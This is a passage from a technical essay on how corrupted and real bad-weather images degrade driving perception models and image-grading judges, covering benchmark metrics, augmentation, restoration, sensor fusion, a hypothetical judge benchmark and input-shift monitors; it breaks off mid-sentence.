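The ImageNet-C benchmark set the pattern for robustness tests in 2019. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and applied fifteen kinds of corruption, including fog, blur, noise and compression, each at five severities. The labels stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the corruption.

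In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Xie, Kong and colleagues applied the method to driving. Xie and Kong also led DriveBench. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, tests models that combine several camera views into one map of the scene from above, often with a 3D box around each vehicle and pedestrian. They took 36,114 images from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving recorded with six cameras, and simulated brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, crashed cameras and lost frames, each at three severities. The resulting dataset, nuScenes-C, has 866,736 images (36,114 × 8 × 3).

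A severity level here is just a setting in the code. The crashed-camera corruption, for example, switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on the level. The researchers chose levels that would not destroy performance, and "hard" fog and "hard" snow may not be equally damaging.

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark for lidar, a sensor that times laser pulses to measure distance and returns a cloud of points. Its eight corruptions include fog, snow, wet roads, blocked beams and interference from other cars' lidars. It simulates fog with a physical model. A pulse travels to an object and back, so fog multiplies its strength by e^(−2αd), where d is the distance to the object and α describes how quickly the fog weakens light. With α = 0.02 per metre, the echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away has 30% of its clear-air strength, and at 60 metres it has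 9%. If the fog's own echo is stronger than the pedestrian's, the simulated lidar records a point in the fog instead.

In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that use cameras and lidar together on ten corruptions, some affecting one sensor and some affecting both. Fog had to be consistent between the two sensors, so they defined its severity as visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres. This scale is more useful than an image-filter setting because an overseer can compare 50 metres with a weather report.

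These benchmarks keep the original labels even when a corruption hides the object. Robo3D, for instance, deletes lidar points from vehicles to imitate weak echoes from dark paint, but leaves the labelled boxes in place. That makes sense for driving, since the car has to avoid the vehicle either way. But the score doesn't separate objects the detector could have found but missed from objects that no detector could have found from the data.

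### Two measures that rank detectors differently

RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds objects without reporting ones that aren't there. The other half depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects it finds.

Write S(c, s) for a detector's score under corruption c at severity s, and B(c, s) for the score of a fixed baseline detector. The corruption error and the resilience rate are

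corruption error(c) = Σₛ [1 − S(c, s)] / Σₛ [1 − B(c, s)]

resilience rate(c) = Σₛ S(c, s) / (3 × clean score)

The sums run over the three severities. Averaging over all the corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the mean resilience rate (mRR). The mCE compares a detector's errors with the baseline's, so lower is better. The mRR is the average share of its clean score that a detector keeps under corruption, so higher is better. MultiCorrupt's "resistance ability" is the same calculation as the resilience rate.

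Two of RoboBEV's camera detectors show how the measures can disagree. DETR3D is the baseline, and BEVFormer is a later design that also uses earlier video frames.

| Detector | Clean | Fog | Darkness | Snow | Mean of all eight corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 0.517 | 0.407 | 0.252 | 0.186 | 0.313 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.279 | 0.191 | 0.299 |

BEVFormer leads DETR3D by 0.095 on clean images but by only 0.014 on corrupted ones. Its mean resilience rate, the share of its clean score that it keeps under corruption, is 0.313 / 0.517, or about 0.60, compared with 0.71 for DETR3D. Its mean corruption error, which measures its errors relative to DETR3D's, is 98%, so it still makes slightly fewer errors overall. Its corruption error is (1 − 0.407) / (1 − 0.391), or 97%, in fog and 104% in darkness, where it makes more errors than DETR3D.

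The two models are nearly equal choices for bad weather. BEVFormer's resilience rate is lower mostly because its clean score is higher. The highest mean resilience rate among RoboBEV's camera detectors, 77%, belongs to a model that scores only 0.262 on clean images. That model averages 0.20 under corruption, about a third less than BEVFormer.

The resilience rate is even more misleading for judges. A judge that ignores the image has a resilience rate of 1. Accuracy on a choice between two answers also cannot easily fall below 50%, so a judge that can only guess in fog still keeps much of its score.

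Across the 30 camera models in RoboBEV, better scores on clean images usually went with better scores on corrupted ones, but not with better resilience. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern for 34 lidar models. If judges behave similarly, clean accuracy is a reasonable first filter when choosing one for bad weather, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy the judge will keep in those conditions.

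Performance also varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DETR3D kept 93% of its clean score in simulated fog but 45% in snow. A detector called BEVerse kept 68% when cameras failed but only 13% in darkness. How much a corruption changes an image's appearance is a poor guide to how much it lowers the score. Xie and colleagues found that motion blur barely changed the distribution of pixel values but caused large losses, while fog and brightness changed it more and caused small ones.

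### Simulated weather and real weather

Simulated fog may have looked mild because it was milder than fog on a road. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded real fog and snow around Beijing in winter from a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars. They also used published toolkits to add simulated weather to their clear recordings. The table shows how well a camera detector trained on clear images located cars, measured by average precision out of 100.

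| Weather | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |

In light snow, the detector's scores on all three simulations were within 25% of its score on real images. In fog, it scored about three to four times as high on simulated images as on real ones. Lidar in light snow showed the opposite error, with a detector scoring 54.1 on real recordings and between 15.1 and 33.2 on simulated ones. Simulation therefore doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on how much real weather lowers detection scores.

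The real and simulated recordings differ in streets and traffic as well as weather. Some scores repeat exactly across several conditions, probably because a toolkit left that sensor's data unchanged. If so, the lidar detector scored about 33 on the unaltered recordings used to make the simulations, lower than the 37.6 it scored in real fog. The real foggy scenes were then no harder for lidar, so harder traffic probably doesn't explain the camera's very low score.

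Part of that score may reflect cars that weren't visible. Wang and colleagues took the labels from the lidar data and transferred them to the camera images. If the lidar detected a car through the fog and the camera detector didn't, that counts as a miss, even if the image contains no trace of the car. This method is good for establishing what was on the road, but it can't show how well the detector read the camera images.

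RoboBEV compared the pixel distributions of simulated and real bad weather to check whether its corruptions were realistic, and found them similar. This is weak support, because RoboBEV also found that pixel distributions don't predict how much performance drops. A more convincing check was to train models on the simulated corruptions and test them on real night and rain, which also shows how much this kind of training helps.

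### Training on damaged images

The simplest way to make a detector more robust is augmentation, which means damaging some of the training images while keeping their labels. Xie and colleagues did this with their own corruptions and measured the detection score again:

| Detector and training | Clean | Snow | Crashed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, standard | 0.517 | 0.186 | 0.315 |
| BEVFormer, augmented | 0.517 | 0.381 | 0.327 |
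| PETR, standard | 0.455 | 0.263 | 0.292 |
| PETR, augmented | 0.426 | 0.385 | 0.281 |

Augmentation doubled BEVFormer's score in snow with almost no loss on clean images, while PETR lost 6% of its clean score. It helped little when cameras crashed, presumably because the model can't reconstruct the information in the missing views. The snow result overstates the method's benefit because the training and test images had the same kind of simulated snow. The researchers warn against this practice when comparing models' robustness.

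The gains were smaller in real conditions. A detector trained on daytime images scored 0.085 at night, and augmentation raised that to 0.125, still less than a third of its daytime score of 0.388. Augmentation raised the score in rain of a detector trained on dry roads from 0.320 to 0.330.

Real examples of bad weather helped more in S2R-Bench. The camera detector trained on them scored 21.5 in real fog, up from 7.9, though its score in light snow fell from 25.2 to 23.3. A version trained only on simulated weather scored 1.8 in real fog, but it scored no more than 9.1 on any test, simulated or real, so it had barely learned to detect cars. Its result is therefore weak evidence about whether adding simulated weather to ordinary training helps.

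VLMs can also benefit from damage during training. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the embeddings rather than the pictures. By default, they added noise to 10% of an image's embeddings and masked another 2%, and the language model had to help recover the clean versions from its middle layers. This extra task ends with training, so the finished model costs no more to run. They then tested the models on images with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, at the highest severity. These are results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the standard version received the same further training without the extra task:

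| Test | Corruption | Standard: clean, corrupted | Denoising: clean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about scenes) | Weather | 60.2, 54.7 | 64.6, 62.3 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | Weather | 87.2, 81.5 | 88.1, 84.3 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | Blur | 82.3, 19.9 | 84.2, 22.3 |

The POPE test is the closest to asking whether someone is on a crossing. Bad weather lowered the model's POPE score by 5.7 points without denoising and by 3.8 with it. Even with denoising, the model lost nearly three quarters of its score on blurred text, probably because the blur had removed the letters' detail. These results are for question answering, and a judge built on the same model could still prefer the more detailed answer in fog.

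Arena has used augmentation to train a reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge of generated images on about 5 million human votes. During training, brightness, contrast and saturation were randomly varied and noise was added to the pixels, so that the judge would depend less on these low-level properties. An image generator trained with this judge and several other rewards gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. That gain reflects the whole method, so it doesn't measure the augmentation's contribution, and the method was not designed for fog.

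Augmentation is also riskier for a judge than for a detector. People may have preferred a generated picture because of its lighting. If training changes the brightness but keeps the original vote, the judge learns to give less weight to lighting. Adding thick fog is worse, because unless the developer changes the label to "cannot tell" once the frame is unreadable, training teaches the judge to choose an answer that reports a pedestrian it cannot detect.

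### Restoring the image first

Another approach is to repair the image before the model uses it. DriveBench gave VLMs an image-restoration tool and reported gains on corrupted images. But some of the models it tested scored as well without any image, so a higher score after restoration does not by itself show that the model used the restored image.

In a more controlled study, *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues found mixed results. They trained a module to turn the embeddings of damaged images into clean ones. They connected a common image encoder to four VLMs through a "readout", a trained layer that converts embeddings into a form the language model can use. They compared restored and unrestored embeddings, with the readout either unchanged or adapted to its new input.

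With the original readout, restoration often lowered scores. LLaVA-1.5's score on TallyQA, a counting test, fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Adapting the readout to the restored embeddings raised the score to 54.7, but adapting it to the unrestored ones gave 55.3. Across four models and nine tests, adapting the readout to restored embeddings gave a higher score than leaving it unchanged in 33 of 36 cases. When the readout was adapted to each kind of embedding, the restored embeddings scored higher than the unrestored ones in only 10 of the 36.

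One plausible reason is that the readout had learned to use the encoder's ordinary output, which restoration changed in unfamiliar ways. The restoration module may also have been poor, since it didn't bring the embeddings closer to the clean ones on a sample from one of the tests. Even so, a developer who wants to add restoration to a judge should compare it with adapting the judge to damaged images, which may work as well and needs no extra component.

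Restoring pixels carries a further risk for judges, because a restorer that has learned what streets usually look like may turn a grey smudge into a sharp pedestrian or a clean stretch of road. The judge would then receive the restorer's guess as a clear image, with no sign that the original was unreadable. The overseer should at least keep the original frame and have the judge grade both versions.

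### Adding another sensor

A second sensor can supply information that the camera lacks. A survey by Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, collected results on KITTI-C, another corrupted driving dataset. Three camera-only detectors lost 62% to 73% of their average precision, which was already low on clean images, while six lidar-only detectors lost 14% to 24%. However, the survey estimates that a lidar costs $10,000 to $100,000 and a camera $100 to $1,000.

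Song and colleagues conclude that detectors combining camera and lidar are the most robust, but their figures don't clearly support this. The individual results show that the four combined detectors lost 16% to 22% on average, about the same as lidar alone. In simulated fog, they kept 52% to 82% of their clean scores, while five of the six lidar-only detectors kept 82% to 94%. The overall averages aren't strictly comparable, because the designs differ in other ways and the combined detectors faced some camera faults that the lidar-only ones did not. Still, adding a camera evidently doesn't guarantee better results in fog.

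Bad camera images can even make a detector perform worse than it would with lidar alone. In RoboBEV, a lidar-only version of the BEVFusion detector scored 0.693. Adding clean camera images raised the score to 0.714, but the detector had no effective way to ignore dark images, which lowered it to 0.679. With the cameras completely black, the combined version scored about the same (0.680).

Losing most of the lidar data was far worse. When the researchers kept only the lidar points in front of the car, BEVFusion's detection score fell to 0.334, or 47% of its original value, and its mean average precision fell from 0.685 to 0.079, or 12%. The detector missed most objects, but the detection score fell less because half of it depends on how accurately the detector describes the objects it does find. An overseer who used only the detection score would seriously underestimate the failure.

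The way a model combines its sensors appears to affect its robustness. The five detectors in MultiCorrupt kept between 80% and 87% of their clean scores on average. The best was CMT, whose training included examples with one sensor missing. The runner-up, SparseFusion, processes each sensor in a largely separate branch. The worst, DeepInteraction, mixes data from the two sensors early and kept only 58% of its score in fog, compared with 81% for CMT. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that early mixing lets faults in one sensor spread to the other. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but five detectors that differ in many respects are too few to establish it.

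Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog more easily than light, but its images are coarse. In S2R-Bench's real-fog data, detectors using only one of the two radars scored 9.0 and 2.7, compared with 7.9 for the camera and 37.6 for lidar. Combining the camera with each radar gave 14.0 and 16.3. These combinations used a different detector, so the extra sensor may not explain all of the improvement, but the result is consistent with two weak sensors compensating for some of each other's weaknesses.

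Most models that judge images have no lidar or radar data, but a second camera can serve a similar purpose. In Guan and colleagues' robot experiments, requiring a second view to confirm each success prevented most of the harm from the model's mistakes. Two cameras on the same foggy street would probably fail together, so a second source is useful only if it fails under different conditions from the first.

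### A proposed benchmark for judges

The following is a proposal, and all its results are hypothetical. It uses the controlled corruptions from the driving benchmarks and adds fixed answers and labels for what people can still read, which are necessary for testing a judge.

The benchmark would start with 200 pedestrian crossings and two clear photographs of each, one with a pedestrian and one without. Both photographs would come with the same two answers, "someone is on the crossing" and "the crossing is empty", written to be similar in length and detail. The answers would stay the same in all weather. A judge that ignored the image would choose the same answer for both photographs of a crossing, so it would be right exactly half the time.

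Each of the 400 photographs would appear once clean and once at each of four severities of five corruptions (fog, darkness, motion blur, compression and lens dirt), for a total of 400 × 21 = 8,400 images. The fog levels would correspond to visibility in metres, as in MultiCorrupt, and one would be thick enough to hide the crossing. For lens dirt, the testers could use the method of Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, which adds patches of adjustable opacity to nuScenes images and makes the patches more prominent in bright areas.

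To label each image as readable or unreadable, five people would answer the question about it, with "cannot tell" as a third option. Nobody would see the same crossing twice, because a person who remembered the clear photograph could not judge the foggy one on its own. At ten seconds each, the 42,000 answers would take about 117 hours. An image would count as readable if at least four people chose the right answer, and as unreadable if at least four chose "cannot tell". The rest, including any images that misled people, would form a disputed group with separate results.

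People may find it easier to confirm that a pedestrian is on a crossing than to confirm that the crossing is empty. In moderate fog, a dark coat may still stand out, but a grey patch where nobody is visible could hide someone. Each image therefore needs its own label, because the same fog setting may leave a photograph of a pedestrian readable and a photograph of an empty crossing unreadable.

**Two runs for each judge.** In the first run, the judge would have to choose one of the two answers. This would measure how much it can still read, using a version of the resilience rate that starts from chance:

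retained skill = (accuracy when corrupted − 50%) / (accuracy when clean − 50%)

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on clean images and 75% in fog. The ordinary resilience rate is 75 / 90, or 0.83. Retained skill counts only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, so it is 25 / 40, or 0.63. The calculation should use only crossings where both photographs are readable, so that guessing still gives 50%. If clean accuracy is close to 50%, the testers should leave out the ratio and report that the judge doesn't use the image.

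In the second run, the judge could also answer "cannot tell". The results for readable and unreadable images would stay separate, because combining them can reward guessing. Suppose that in thick fog 240 of the 400 images are readable, 120 are unreadable and 40 are disputed. Two judges do equally well on the readable ones, but only the second recognises when an image is unreadable:

| Result in thick fog | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
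|---|---|---|
| Readable: right | 204 | 204 |
| Readable: wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Readable: "cannot tell" | 12 | 12 |
| Unreadable: guess that matches the clear photograph | 48 | 0 |
| Unreadable: guess that contradicts it | 42 | 0 |
| Unreadable: "cannot tell" | 30 | 120 |
| Accuracy using the clear photograph's labels | 70% | 57% |

A conventional corruption benchmark, which keeps the original labels, would rank Judge 1 well ahead. Scoring readable and unreadable images separately shows that both judges are wrong on 10% of the readable images, and that Judge 1 also gives an unsupported verdict on 75% of the unreadable ones.

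A model might pick up a faint difference in contrast that people miss, so the human labels are not a perfect limit on what a machine can read. The first run can test for this, because a judge that scores well above 50% on crossings where people could read neither photograph must be using some information in the pixels. The testers would then have to check whether it has detected the pedestrian or an accidental clue, such as a difference in the time of day.

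An error rate of 10% on 240 images has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, even if the images are independent. The 42 images of one crossing are not independent, so the testers should calculate margins by resampling whole crossings. They should also keep one or two corruptions secret, because developers could train on any they know about.

The S2R-Bench results show that the test needs some images taken in real bad weather. Fixed cameras could photograph some of the crossings in clear weather and again in natural fog, while lidar or a person at the roadside recorded whether anyone was there. If a judge did much worse in real fog than in simulated fog with a similar share of readable images, the testers would know that the simulation was missing something that affects the judge's performance.

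## How can an overseer tell that the images have shifted?

In the proposed benchmark, the testers add the fog themselves, so they know which images are foggy. In deployment, images arrive without those labels, and the overseer has to notice the fog before results about foggy images are useful. Shift detection means using the images or a model's internal signals to decide whether new images differ from a reference set.

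### Unusual images, changed streams and wrong verdicts

An overseer may want to know whether an image is unusual, whether the stream of images has changed, or whether the judge is now wrong. The answers to these three questions often differ. A sharp photograph of someone crossing the road on stilts is unusual, but the judge may grade it correctly, and one such photograph doesn't mean the stream has changed. An evening of light mist changes the stream even if every frame resembles something in the reference set. A judge that gives higher scores to more detailed answers can be wrong about an ordinary frame.

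An experiment on aircraft landing shows how much these answers can differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector to find the runway in an image and added monitors that could reject images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Another measured four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. A third compared the detector's internal activations with those from its correct detections.

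Only the last two monitors could respond to added fog, since fog doesn't change the aircraft's position. These figures follow from the published rates:

| Images and monitor | Images rejected | Detector wrong, all images | Detector wrong, rejected images | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, image properties | 19% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 20% |
| Ordinary, activations | 11% | 20.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
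| Thickest fog, image properties | 95% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 96% |
| Thickest fog, activations | 17% | 29.3% | 47.1% | 27% |

The image-property monitor, which Dario and colleagues describe as effective against corruption, caught 96% of the errors in the thickest fog, but only by rejecting nearly every image. The detector was wrong about as often on the rejected images as on all of them, so a rejection meant that the image was foggy but gave almost no indication of whether the detector had failed. The activation monitor was better at telling errors from correct outputs, but it missed nearly three quarters of the errors in fog.

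To estimate how often a judge is wrong, the overseer needs the right answers for some of the new images, which people could provide by labelling a random sample of recent frames. If the judge were wrong on 20 of 100 labelled frames, its estimated error rate would be 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Shift detectors can help the overseer decide when to pay for such a sample.

### Detectors for a single image

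The simplest detector uses the judge's confidence. If the judge gives answers A and B probabilities P(A) and P(B), the maximum softmax probability is

MSP = max(P(A), P(B))

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. For the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, it is 0.82.

The energy score uses the raw scores instead:

energy = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The energy for the same two scores is −2.20. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. If fog lowered both scores by 3 points, the maximum softmax probability would stay at 0.82, but the energy would rise to 0.80. Energy can therefore be used to detect a uniform fall in scores that doesn't change the maximum softmax probability. However, Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts, so a difference in energy between prompts may not indicate an unfamiliar input.

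Other detectors measure how far an image's embedding h lies from the embeddings of reference images. The Mahalanobis distance is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. Suppose an embedding had just two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 in the reference set. A change of 2 in the first number would give a distance of 0.5, and the same change in the second would give a distance of 4. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies this formula to embeddings of a robot's camera images and pose.

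The mean can be a poor reference point. If the reference set contains day and night scenes, its mean may lie between the two groups, where there are no images at all. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by averaging the distances to the k closest reference embeddings:

dₖ(h) = (1/k) Σ ‖h − hⱼ‖, summed over the k nearest hⱼ

*DistAL* (2026), a training method for robots, uses such a distance because the distance predicted robot failures better than the other detectors compared. *DistAL* also notes that a robot recovering from a mistake may see unfamiliar images and still succeed.

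| Detector | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The judge's probability for each answer |
| Energy score | The judge's raw scores |
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | Embeddings of the new image and the reference images |
| Two-sample test, described below | Any of these numbers for a batch of images |

Many judges are available only through an interface that returns text. The overseer can estimate P(A) by repeating the same request and counting the verdicts, but cannot obtain the judge's raw scores or embeddings. The overseer can also ask a VLM about the conditions directly, since the models in DriveBench could often name a corruption when asked. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) investigates this use of VLMs with images from a vehicle's cameras.

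Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that confidence and embedding distance have limits that better formulas cannot remove. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The method ranked a random dog picture as more unusual than a random ordinary picture 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), and guessing would give 50%. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its embeddings mixed the two. Confidence fails differently, because a classifier can be unsure how to label an ordinary picture that contains several objects.

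Most of their experiments concern new kinds of object, but one of their arguments applies directly to fog. Developers try to keep a model's output the same when lighting or weather changes, and the better they succeed, the less anyone can tell about the weather from the output. Training a judge on artificially fogged images might therefore make it more accurate in fog but make its confidence and embeddings less useful for detecting fog.

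### Using a separate encoder

An overseer who has the images can run a different encoder on them without access to the judge. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested this with publicly available encoders. They fitted a probability model to the embeddings of ordinary street scenes and treated low-probability images as unusual.

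With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, the best encoder overall missed 36% of images with light simulated fog and none with thick fog. On real photographs, it missed between 2% and 8% of the images taken in fog, at night or in snow, and 35% of those taken in rain. Light fog and rain change a picture less, so a judge may still be able to read some of the missed images.

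Detectors that used the driving model's own signals often did much worse. Keser and colleagues tested several on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. In thick simulated fog, the network's energy score had an AUROC of 0.49. Nearest-neighbour distance in its embeddings had 0.57, so how well that method works depends on the embeddings it uses. A method based on the network's gradients reached 0.98, but it needs full access to the network.

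They also checked whether unusual images led to more errors. When they kept only the quarter of Indian street scenes that the monitor rated most familiar, one network's accuracy, measured by how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones, rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Familiarity is evidently somewhat related to accuracy, but gaining nearly six points meant discarding three quarters of the images. At the usual threshold, the monitor flagged nearly every Indian image, so a simple alarm would not have helped the overseer choose among them.

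### Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a reward model

An early test of shift detection on a reward model used text. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that compares English summaries, translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and used the energy score to detect the translations.

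| Translated text | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC of energy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 0.63 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.77 |

LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score because it needs only the reward model's outputs, not its training data, which developers don't always release. But the score detects shift poorly. A simple language-identification program could separate French from English almost perfectly, whereas at a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the energy score misclassified 60% to 72% of the other. Translated prompts were the hardest to detect, which matters for a reward model that judges images because the image is part of the prompt.

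Later work on text reward models uses other signals. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures Mahalanobis distance inside a specially designed reward model and finds that responses which exploit the reward lie much farther from ordinary ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the disagreement among K reward models trained on different data or from different random starting points:

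disagreement = standard deviation of R₁(x, a), …, R_K(x, a)

An overseer could do a similar calculation with several image judges that it can access only through interfaces, if their scores are on comparable scales. But if the judges all score more detailed answers higher, they would still agree with each other on foggy images, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the shift.

Distance and disagreement can also give conflicting signals. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained more conservatively produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but uncertainty about the reward for those responses increased. An overseer who tracked only distance would have concluded that the reward model had become more reliable.

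No one appears to have run a direct counterpart to LeVine's experiment on a reward model that receives images. The closest evidence comes from a model that scores road scenes for hazards.

### When the verdict changes but the embedding barely moves

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to score 2,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. CLIP puts images and text in the same embedding space, so it can measure how well a picture matches a description. The hazard score is

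H(x) = highest similarity to a hazard description − highest similarity to a safe description

The hazard descriptions include "a pedestrian crossing the road" and the safe ones include "a clear road with no obstacles". A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards applied seven corruptions at five severities and compared two kinds of change between the original image x and its corrupted version x′:

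embedding drift = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

decision drift = |H(x) − H(x′)|

Here f(x) is the image's embedding. If the two always increased together, their rank correlation would be 1.

| Corruption | Rank correlation | Verdicts changed | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
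| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

With JPEG compression, the embedding and the verdict moved together fairly closely. Motion blur and occlusion changed many more verdicts, often while the embedding moved relatively little. Motion blur mostly changed verdicts from hazard to no hazard, while occlusion mostly did the reverse. Richards had no human hazard labels, so some of the changed verdicts may be corrections rather than new errors.

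The geometry explains why the two measures can separate. While the same hazard and safe descriptions remain the best matches, the score depends only on the embedding's position along the line between those two descriptions. Movement along that line changes the score, and movement at right angles to it doesn't. This gives an upper limit:

decision drift ≤ L × embedding drift

where L is the distance between the embeddings of the two descriptions. Richards estimated L at 0.70 to 1.10, but the largest changes in the data corresponded to a slope of only about 0.05 to 0.07. At a slope of 0.06, an image with a hazard score of 0.01 could change verdict after an embedding drift of 0.17, while one with a score of 0.05 would need a drift of 0.83. The size of the drift alone doesn't show whether the verdict is at risk, because that also depends on how close the image was to the threshold.

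A detector that uses only embeddings has no good single threshold. If the overseer sets it low enough to catch damaging motion blur, the detector will also flag a lot of harmless compression, and a higher threshold will miss changed verdicts. Also tracking the gap between the judge's scores for A and B would help identify verdicts that a small change could reverse.

Deployment is also harder than this experiment, because the overseer has no clean copy of a foggy frame to compare it with. *Lost in Fog* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own monitor, which compares a driving model's written explanations for clean and noisy versions of an image. Even with the clean version, the monitor caught only 63.3% of failures under severe noise, because the model kept writing fluent explanations as its planned path went wrong.

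### Monitors that predict errors

Driving researchers also train monitors to predict errors directly, using examples where they know whether the perception model failed. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents one for two camera-based object detectors. It combines signals from four layers of the detector to predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. Across both detectors and two datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and it failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames with a missed object.

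The 3% figure makes the monitor look better than it is. It comes from the setting with the lowest AUROC, 0.72, and a monitor with both of those numbers must also flag at least 26% of error-free frames. In that setting, a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.70, so access to the internal layers added little.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested the value of internal access more systematically. One of their systems plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a path as a failure if it differed from a human driver's by more than 2 metres on average or introduced a collision.

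| Information used to predict failure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Unusualness of the front-camera embedding | 0.50 |
| Planner's internal signals, trained on failures | 0.84 |
| Planned path, car's motion and driving command, trained on failures | 0.90 |
| Both of the above sets of signals, trained on failures | 0.89 |

The unusualness of the image did not help predict these failures. A monitor trained on failures did well without access to the model's internals, which is encouraging for overseers who can reach a judge only through an interface. The comparison somewhat favours the outputs, because the planned path is part of the definition of failure. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as passing within a metre of another road user, internal signals and outputs predicted it about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.70. They didn't test the monitors by deliberately changing the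 weather. To train a similar monitor, an overseer would also need labelled examples of a judge's errors.

Monitors for lidar have difficulty too. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests monitors that predict whether a lidar detector has missed a road user in the area ahead of the car. The detector did so in 15% of the test frames. When set to catch 95% of those frames, the best monitor also flagged 76% of the frames without a miss. Only about 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% if it flagged every frame.

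### When most alarms are false

Even a far more accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if degraded images are rare. Suppose that 1% of images are degraded and that a detector flags 95% of degraded images and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are degraded and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary images. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16

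so about five alarms in six are false. On a day when half the images are foggy, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be right when only 1% of images are degraded, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

An alarm is even weaker evidence that the judge has made an error. If the judge is wrong on 30% of degraded images and 10% of ordinary ones, whether or not the detector flags them, it would make an average of 28.5 + 49.5 = 78 errors on the 590 flagged images, or 13%. Its error rate over all 10,000 images would be 10.2%. The alarms would therefore barely help the overseer find wrong verdicts, even though the detector is very good at recognising degraded images.

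### Pooling images over time

Fog lasts for many frames, while a reflection or a passing lorry may cause a false alarm in only a few. The overseer can therefore wait to raise an alarm until the detector flags at least 5 frames in a group of 20. If false alarms are independent, this happens in about 0.26% of clear groups and almost every foggy one. With 1% of groups foggy, about 80% of the overseer's alarms would be right, compared with 16% when it judges single images. A detector that flagged only half of the foggy frames would still reach the threshold in 99% of foggy groups.

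Consecutive frames are rarely independent, however. If every pair of n frames has a correlation of ρ in its detector scores, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

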